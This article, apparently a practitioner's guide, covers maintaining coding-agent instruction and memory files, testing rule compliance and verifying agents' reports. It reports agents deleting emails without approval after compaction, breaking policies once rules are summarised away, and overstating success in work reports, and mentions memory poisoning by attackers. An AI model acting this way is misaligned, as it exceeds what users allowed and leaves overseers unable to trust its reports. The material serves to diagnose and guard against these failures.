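Their clearest test used 19 puzzles from a set based on ARC-AGI, in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 without memory. The researchers then gave it the correct solutions and had it update its lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

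The drop may be exaggerated because the test started with puzzles the model had just solved, and some of those successes could have been luck. But in a repeat with 33 puzzles and ten runs, average accuracy still fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds. The bad notes were worse than no notes, much as the bad standard was worse than none in the tests by Mohammadi and colleagues.

To find out which part of the process caused the damage, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same material in the same order and restricted what it could do with its memory.

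| What the model did with its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only added lessons, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons, but never edited them | 64.0% |
| Only added lessons, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the raw records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

The paper describes rewriting in place as the most damaging single step, but its table doesn't show this clearly. Banning rewriting gained about 7 points, and hiding the earlier lessons gained another 20. A flawed lesson seems to distort the next one even when the model can't edit the flawed one. Deleting lessons helped, so a maintainer has no reason to avoid removing bad notes.

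Raw records did better because they kept the details that a lesson leaves out. In a simulated household, the lessons lost the conditions under which they applied, so advice for moving an object misled the agent on tasks where it had to clean the object first. The model also merged lessons from unrelated kinds of puzzle, and when it saw many similar puzzles, it wrote lessons that fitted only those.

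An invented example from a billing project shows how a condition can disappear:

1. "On 3 March the payment tests failed because the test server was down. They passed an hour later."
2. "Payment tests can fail when the server is down."
3. "Payment tests are unreliable."
4. "Ignore failures in the payment tests."

Each version is a fairly reasonable summary of the one before, but the last is dangerous. An agent that reads only the last version can't discover the mistake, because the rewriting has removed the date and the cause. If the first version still exists, anyone can check the last one against it.

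Stronger models had the same problem to a lesser degree. When GPT-5.5 managed its own memory, its accuracy rose from 78% to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, so it still did better than with no memory. These tests used puzzles, and the others used simulated shopping, household and office tasks, so the figures may not hold for notes about a software project. Keeping raw records isn't a complete solution either, since Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the records grow without limit and that agents will eventually need some form of summary.

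An agent can update its memory without rewriting its notes. *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adjusts the links between notes each time it uses them, but doesn't change the text of the notes. These adjustments improved its performance on tests of long-term memory.

### Outdated and untested notes

A single event can make several notes false. If a user moves to another city, the notes about their gym and their route to work are probably wrong too, though the user may mention only the move. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 scenarios in which new information contradicted something the model had learned earlier. The best model got 55.2% of the questions right. Models often found the new information but failed to act on it, or accepted an outdated assumption because the user's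 question contained it.

*PACMI* (2026) describes a system that handles such knock-on effects by recording which notes depend on which others. When new evidence replaces a note, the system identifies the dependent notes that may no longer hold and keeps the old versions as history. If each note names its source, a maintainer can do something similar by hand, using a text search to find the notes that rely on a source when it changes.

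A note can also be false from the start, as a confabulation is. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes that an approach always fails, never tries it again, and so never finds out that the note is wrong. The paper suggests checking such conclusions against outside evidence and letting unconfirmed ones expire. Errorless learning addresses a similar risk in patients by preventing wrong answers during learning.

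### Rules that disappear from memory

A memory can also become misleading when it loses something true. Some systems save space by deleting their least useful notes. *Novel Memory Forgetting Techniques for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), for instance, scores each note on how recent it is, how often the agent has used it and how closely it matches the current request. When the memory is full, the notes with the lowest scores become candidates for deletion.

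A rule such as "never restore a backup over the live database" would do badly on all three counts. It may be a year old, nobody may have needed it since, and it has little in common with today's request to change a button. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security risks, argues that selecting memories by how much they help with tasks will gradually remove such constraints. The survey does not test this claim with an experiment. Groff relies on it for a sensible design rule, which is to use such scores to rank notes but never to delete them.

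There is better evidence on compaction. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a summary may omit a constraint because it appeared only once or took up few words. In *Governance Decay* (2026), no model broke a policy while the full text was in its context, but after one compaction the models broke it in 30% of cases. One model, GLM, broke the policy in 60% of cases when the researchers gave it a summary that left the policy out, and in none when they put the policy back into the same summary.

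*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30% of sessions. The rate fell to 13% when the user repeated the constraint right after compaction, so restoring a rule doesn't always make an agent follow it.

The effect is less clear in recorded coding sessions. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), agents broke 7 of the 24 constraints (29%) that a summary had dropped and that later came up again, compared with 26 of 137 (19%) that the summary had kept. The difference could easily be due to chance. Half of the dropped constraints never mattered again, which might be why the summaries left them out.

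A constraint that a user states only in conversation is the most likely to be lost during compaction, so a rule that has to last should go in the main instruction file, which Claude Code rereads afterward.

### A maintenance procedure

The procedure below combines these findings with some guesswork, because most of the experiments tested one problem at a time. It starts with a file in two parts, here for the same invented billing project:

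```
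## Rules (follow these even where existing code does not)
- Store money as whole cents in all new code.
  Source: finance team decision, 2026-09-14.

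## Descriptions (if the code disagrees, follow the code
   and list the disagreement in your final reply)
- Progress messages go to the log, through `billing/log.py`.
  Checked against the code: 2026-11-20.
```

1. **Separate rules from descriptions.** For each entry, ask whether a change in the code could make it false. If so, it is a description. If the entry records a decision that the code doesn't follow yet, it is a rule, and the wording should make clear that older code is no guide. Delete descriptions that the agent can easily work out for itself, since these can go stale without ever having been much use.

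2. **Give each entry a date and a source.** The source might be a decision, a file or a session in which something went wrong. Version control already records who changed a line and when, so in a shared instruction file the details can go in the commit message and save space. A memory file outside version control needs them in the entry itself. A note without a source should count as a guess until someone checks it.

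3. **Keep the originals.** Save the session log or error message behind each lesson in a separate folder that doesn't load at the start, and put its path in the entry. When a lesson needs changing, write the new version from the original record instead of from the old lesson. It is also better to process several related records together than to revise the lesson after each one, given how much better the single pass did in the puzzle tests.

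4. **Restrict who may edit the rules.** The agent can add dated observations to its own memory file and propose changes to the rules, but a person should approve them. No experiment has tested this restriction directly. The case for it rests on the damage that models do when they rewrite their own lessons, and on the warning from Lin and colleagues that attackers can plant false memories through ordinary use. A hook can refuse any edit to the rules file.

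5. **Review the entries after a change.** When a team replaces a library or a convention, the same commit should update every entry that mentions it. A text search finds most of them, and a reference checker can find paths and functions that no longer exist. Agents' lists of disagreements should cover some of what remains. For each item on a list, someone has to decide whether the file or the code is wrong, because correcting the file automatically would turn every broken rule into a description of the code that broke it. Lessons that nobody has confirmed for a few months can go back to the folder of originals.

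## Testing whether the rules are followed and whether the file helps

An accurate, well-worded file may still make no difference to an agent's work. To find out whether it helps, a maintainer needs to measure whether the agent follows the rules, whether it completes its tasks, and how much time and money the file adds. Following the rules and completing the task need separate measurements because an agent may run every required test without fixing the bug, or fix the bug but forget to update the changelog.

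### Agents with and without a file

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, measured success and cost for four coding agents. The team, based mainly at ETH Zurich, used two sets of tasks:

- 300 tasks came from SWE-bench Lite, a widely used collection of real issues from popular Python projects. None of these projects had an instruction file, so the agents generated one with the command that their makers recommend.
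- 138 new tasks came from 12 less well-known Python projects whose developers had written instruction files. The agents tried these tasks with no file, with the developers' file and with a generated one.

Each agent attempted each task once per condition. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed all the tests.

| File | Tasks | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
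| Generated | 300 from SWE-bench Lite | −0.5 points | +20% |
| Generated | 138 new | −2 points | +23% |
| Written by developers | 138 new | +2.4 points | about +19% |

None of these changes in success was statistically significant. For the developers' files, the p-value was 0.21, so if the files had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. The result is roughly compatible with anything from a one-percentage-point loss to a six-point gain, so a small benefit is possible. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones, which is a reason not to leave a generated file as it is.

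The agents generally followed the instructions in the files. When a file mentioned the package manager uv, they used it an average of 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the extra cost. Overviews of a project's structure did not help them reach the relevant code in fewer steps. Following the instructions also did not make the agents detectably more successful.

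A file can also save time and tokens. Voria and colleagues cite a study in which agents with an AGENTS.md file took 28.6% less time and used 16.6% fewer tokens. The effect probably depends on the file's contents, since a warning about a slow command saves time, while an instruction to test more thoroughly adds work.

### Why a file may not help with the task

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), a smaller study from July, tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 on 17 tasks from three Python projects. Claude Code did 15 of the tasks. Each agent tried each of its tasks three times with no file, three times with the whole AGENTS.md in context, and three times with wiki pages it could open when needed, which produced 288 usable runs.

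| | No file | Whole file in context | Wiki pages on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex CLI | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

Khatri found no measurable effect on success and estimates that any real effect is below 10 percentage points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex. Those limits are tentative because the study was small. Khatri calculates that it had only a 57% chance of detecting a 30-point difference.

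To explain the result, Khatri looked at attempts that had failed only a few tests. One task required code that renews a login token before it expires, but the agent wrote code that retries after a failure. Another agent knew the relevant rule from reading the code but implemented the check wrongly. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked the skill to get the design or the details right, and that no project fact in a file would have prevented these failures. When Khatri reran two of these tasks with and without the file, the file never turned a consistent failure into a pass.

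This explanation is plausible for general project guides, though it rests on a handful of failures. It also suggests that a file should help when the agent lacks a fact it can't work out from the code. Vercel's index of documentation for new features helped in such a case.

Khatri's study also includes a file that may have saved time. One project's AGENTS.md warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt. With it, the average fell to 2.44, and attempts were about 24% shorter. A maintainer who looked only at the pass rate would have missed this difference, though it may be due to chance, since the comparison covers only five tasks and Khatri noticed the pattern afterwards.

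### Rules that the tests don't cover

Many rules have nothing to do with passing tests. For example, a project may require changelog entries to help users, or ban changes to a public interface to protect other people's code. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 303 repair tasks built around requirements like these from real code reviews. In one review, a contributor to the Python library Pydantic had added a feature in a way that would have broken existing code, and a reviewer asked for a compatible design.

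Each task had one set of tests for the repair and another for the reviewer's requirement. Agents using four different models produced 644 repairs that passed the repair tests, but 221 of these (34%) broke the requirement, even though the agents had it in writing. With the repair tests alone, all 644 would have counted as successes.

*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) measured how strongly passing the tests was associated with following a project's design rules. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), the highest value for any agent was about 0.12. *OctoBench* (2026), which scores 217 coding tasks against 7,098 checklist items, also found a consistent gap between solving the task and following the instructions.

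The ETH Zurich result therefore gives some reason to doubt general advice and project overviews, which are mainly meant to help the agent solve the task, but little reason to delete the changelog rule.

### Giving an aid and taking it away

The tests of George's pager and RR's phone were single-case experimental designs, which clinicians use to find out whether an aid helps a particular patient. Each patient received the aid, went without it, and then received it again. *Effects of a Standing Program for Ambulatory Children with Myelomeningocele*, a study of children with a spinal condition, used five phases, partly to check that the children weren't improving simply because they were growing up.

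Withdrawing a useful aid can be hard to justify. *Google Calendar* describes JA, a 43-year-old man with severe memory problems after an assault. The researchers expected that taking his text alerts away would raise ethical issues, so they used control behaviours, for which he received no alerts. JA received alerts for medical appointments, visits to the rehabilitation service and visits to the mosque. The control behaviours were attending social events, passing on messages to his partner and keeping track of his keys. His partner recorded what he forgot for six weeks without the alerts and then, after a week of training, for six weeks with them.

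The researchers used the same measure as Jamieson, non-overlap of all pairs. It compares each week with alerts to each week without them, which gives 36 pairs here. Counting a tie as half, JA forgot a smaller share of the target events in the week with alerts in 32.5 pairs, or 90%. For events that he would have forgotten if his partner had not stepped in, the week with alerts was better in all 36 pairs. The paper calls these results improvements of 90% and 100%, but the percentages measure how consistently the weeks with alerts were better, not how much less he forgot.

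The control behaviours were less informative than the researchers had hoped. JA's record of passing on messages stayed the same, which counts against a general recovery. Some weeks had no social events, so the researchers could not analyse that behaviour statistically. He lost his keys less often because he had started keeping them in one place.

In the eleventh week, JA mislaid his phone and forgot 33% of the target events. After he found it, he forgot none for the rest of the study. This accidental withdrawal of the aid is probably better evidence than the planned controls, although it covers only one week.

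### A test for one rule

Withdrawing a rule from an agent is easier than withdrawing a memory aid from a patient. It raises no ethical problem, and the agent forms no habit, so compliance should return to its starting level when the rule is removed. If it doesn't, the agent may have saved the rule in a memory file or may be copying code it wrote while the rule was in force.

The invented billing project has a rule that suits such a test: "Run `pytest tests/billing` after every change in `billing/`."

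1. **Define compliance before the first run.** The rule applies if the agent edited a file in `billing/`. The agent followed it if the command log shows the billing tests running after the last of those edits. A run of the whole test suite also counts, and so does a run in which some tests fail, because the rule only asks the agent to run them.

2. **Make sure the evidence exists.** Voria and colleagues note that an instruction such as "run the linter" leaves nothing in the finished files. Of the 14,902 instructions they extracted, only 44% were explicit, could be acted on and left a trace that a script could look for. For the others, a maintainer needs the command log or a person's judgment.

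3. **Test the checking script.** Give it one example that follows the rule, one that breaks it and one to which the rule doesn't apply. When Voria and colleagues inspected 94 of their scripts, 27 did not correctly implement the instruction. A common fault was to treat an example in the rule as a requirement. Most of their accepted scripts also reported compliance when there was nothing relevant to check, so runs to which the rule doesn't apply have to be left out.

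4. **Choose varied tasks.** Every task should involve a change in `billing/`. To detect an effect on success as well, it helps to pick tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't. These differ between agents. In Khatri's study, 6 of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted were of this kind for one agent only.

5. **Run the tasks without the rule, with it, and without it again.** Leave the rest of the instruction file unchanged. Start every run from a fresh copy of the project, with no notes or code from earlier runs. If the provider might update the model during the test, alternate several short blocks with and without the rule, so that an update can't be mistaken for the rule's effect.

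6. **Record all three outcomes.** Take compliance from the log, success from tests that the agent can't see, and cost from the provider's usage figures. It is also worth tracking a second rule that stays in the file throughout, as a control behaviour. If compliance with that rule changes too, the cause may be something other than the line being tested.

*The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016 Statement* gives clinicians a 26-item checklist for reporting single-case experiments. A shorter record is enough for a maintainer: the model and harness versions, the exact text of the file, the tasks, and the log of every run.

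Suppose the maintainer uses 20 tasks, runs each three times per phase, and gets these invented results:

| Phase | Ran the billing tests | Solved the task | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 31 of 60 | 43 of 60 | $0.90 |
| With the rule | 55 of 60 | 44 of 60 | $1.05 |
| Without it again | 32 of 60 | 42 of 60 | $0.91 |

The rule clearly changes what the agent does. It costs about 15 cents per run and has no visible effect on the success rate, though a test of this size could easily miss a change of 10 percentage points. The maintainer can delete the rule if another system already runs the billing tests on every commit, but it is worth the 15 cents if nothing else would catch a broken invoice before a customer receives it.

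### How many runs a comparison needs

The rule in the example had a large effect, so a small test was enough to find it. Small improvements need far more runs. For compliance rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of independent runs per condition is:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. To distinguish 90% compliance from 80%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 runs with each version of the file. Distinguishing 90% from 50% takes about 20 runs per version, and 90% from 85% takes nearly 700.

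With 20 runs per version, a maintainer can tell whether a rule works at all, but not whether new wording raised compliance from 80% to 90%. For example, 18 compliant runs out of 20 are compatible with a true compliance rate of about 70% to 97%.

The runs also have to be independent, and actions within one session are not. An agent that skips a rule at the start of a session may be more likely to skip it again later. This matters for rules like McMillan's marker comment, which applied to every function an agent wrote. If N is the total number of actions, m is the number per session and ρ is the correlation between actions in the same session, the number of independent observations is roughly:

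N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Twenty sessions with ten functions each produce 200 observations. If results within a session have a correlation of 0.3, those 200 provide about as much information as 54 independent observations. The simplest solution is to give each session a single result, such as whether the agent followed the rule every time it applied.

Results from repeated runs of the same task are also correlated, because a rule is easier to follow in some tasks than in others. Tsuchida and colleagues therefore averaged the three runs of each task and treated the average as one value. Two hundred runs of one task would give a precise result for that task but very little information about others. Khatri estimates that a study would need 120 to 200 different tasks to detect a 10-point difference in success. More repeats per task also help. In Khatri's simulation, increasing them from three to ten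 raised the chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%.

Few maintainers will do 200 runs to test one sentence, and most rules don't warrant it. It makes sense to test the burdensome or important rules this way and to monitor the rest through ordinary logs.

### Checking the agent's own account

Asking the agent whether it followed the rules would be much easier than testing it, but its answer may be wrong. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports that agents had written about their work in real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%).

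Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success. One agent changed some database code and reported that the necessary tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code skipped every database command because each one began with a comment. The agent had changed the code, so a maintainer who only checked for an edit would have accepted the report.

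Reports of failure seem more trustworthy than reports of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with the record of what the agents had done. The record contradicted nine reports, in all of which the agent said the work was complete. It contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted that the work had failed or was only partly done.

The problem is more common in some agent configurations than in others. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 configurations small jobs with a tempting shortcut. For most configurations, none of the 12 attempts involved both taking the shortcut and calling the job done. The 37% figure counts any unsupported claim in a report, so it covers much more than false claims of completion.

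An agent can honestly report that its code works and still be wrong. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) looked at runs in which an agent's own tests had passed. Even when the agent had run the test file or module where evaluators later put their hidden tests, 28% of its solutions failed them.

Independent records avoid much of this. Kime's team, for example, counted only the datebook checks that staff or the patient's mother had initialled. For an agent, the equivalents are the command log, the changes to the files, and tests that the agent can neither see nor edit. Another model can help compare the agent's report with these records. Yang and colleagues built a detector that checks each claim in a report against the log, and its results closely matched human annotators' judgments. The detector needs the log, so the harness has to keep one.

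### Tracing a missed rule

Suppose the log shows that an agent changed the invoice code and finished without running the billing tests. Rewriting the rule in capital letters can't help if the file never loaded, so it is better to check the possible causes in the order below and stop at the first one that fits. The order follows a rule's path from the file to the finished work. Nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

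1. **Did anyone write the rule down?** Search the instruction file as it was at the time of the run. The rule may exist only in an old conversation, or someone may have deleted it while shortening the file. If it is missing, add it. If it is there but says only "test your work", name the command and the occasion.

2. **Did the harness load it?** Inspect the log or the harness's list of loaded files. In the tests described in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, 242 of the 248 violations by agents working without help happened in runs where they never opened the policy file. The file may also have the wrong name. Tsuchida and colleagues had to save their instruction files under different names for different harnesses, so a rule in CLAUDE.md may never reach an agent that looks for AGENTS.md. Move the rule into a file that always loads, or correct the name.

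3. **Did the agent recognise that the rule applied?** Look for any mention of the rule in the agent's plan or messages. Then describe the same change to a new session and ask which rules apply. If the agent leaves this one out, the trigger is probably unclear, and the rule should name the folder or command concerned. If it names the rule when asked but doesn't act on it alone, new wording is less likely to help than a reminder from a hook when the agent edits the folder.

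4. **Did another instruction take priority?** Check the user's request, the system prompt, other instruction files and any skill the agent opened. A request to "make a quick fix" might be enough to discourage a slow test run. Remove the suspected conflict and run the task again several times. If compliance returns, decide which instruction should win and delete or narrow the other.

A rule that conflicts with the task itself, such as a ban on AI contributions, needs to be enforced by a block outside the agent. In the same tests of contribution rules, none of the four agents withdrew their work in more than 23% of cases, even after a message that named the ban and asked them to withdraw.

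5. **Did the agent lose the rule during the task?** Find the point at which compliance stopped. If the agent ran the tests after its early edits and not after later ones, check whether the harness compacted the conversation in between. Another test is to give the last part of the job to a new session. If the agent then follows the rule, the length of the session is a likely cause. Put the rule where the harness reloads it after compaction, split the job into shorter sessions, or have a hook deliver the rule again.

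6. **Did the agent do the work without recording it?** The log may show that the tests ran, while the final report doesn't mention them or the checklist has no tick. In that case the rule about testing worked, and the missing record needs its own instruction, or better, a script that writes the record automatically. The fault may also be in the checking script, for instance if it looks for `pytest tests/billing` and the agent typed `python -m pytest tests/billing`.

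When a rule adds a step, a check at the end of the run can correct many failures, whatever their cause. In the tests of contribution rules, agents that had skipped a project's required checks got one message naming the rule they had broken. They then ran the checks in 90% to 100% of cases, depending on the agent. When agents had left out a statement that AI had helped with the work, a message corrected this less often, in 55% to 97% of cases, partly because some agents named the wrong company as their maker. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a system that turns the rules in AGENTS.md into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with those checks and 67.0% with the same rules only in the prompt.

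After any repair, the maintainer should rerun the same task several times. An agent that skips the tests in 30% of runs would still run them in five straight reruns about 17% of the time.
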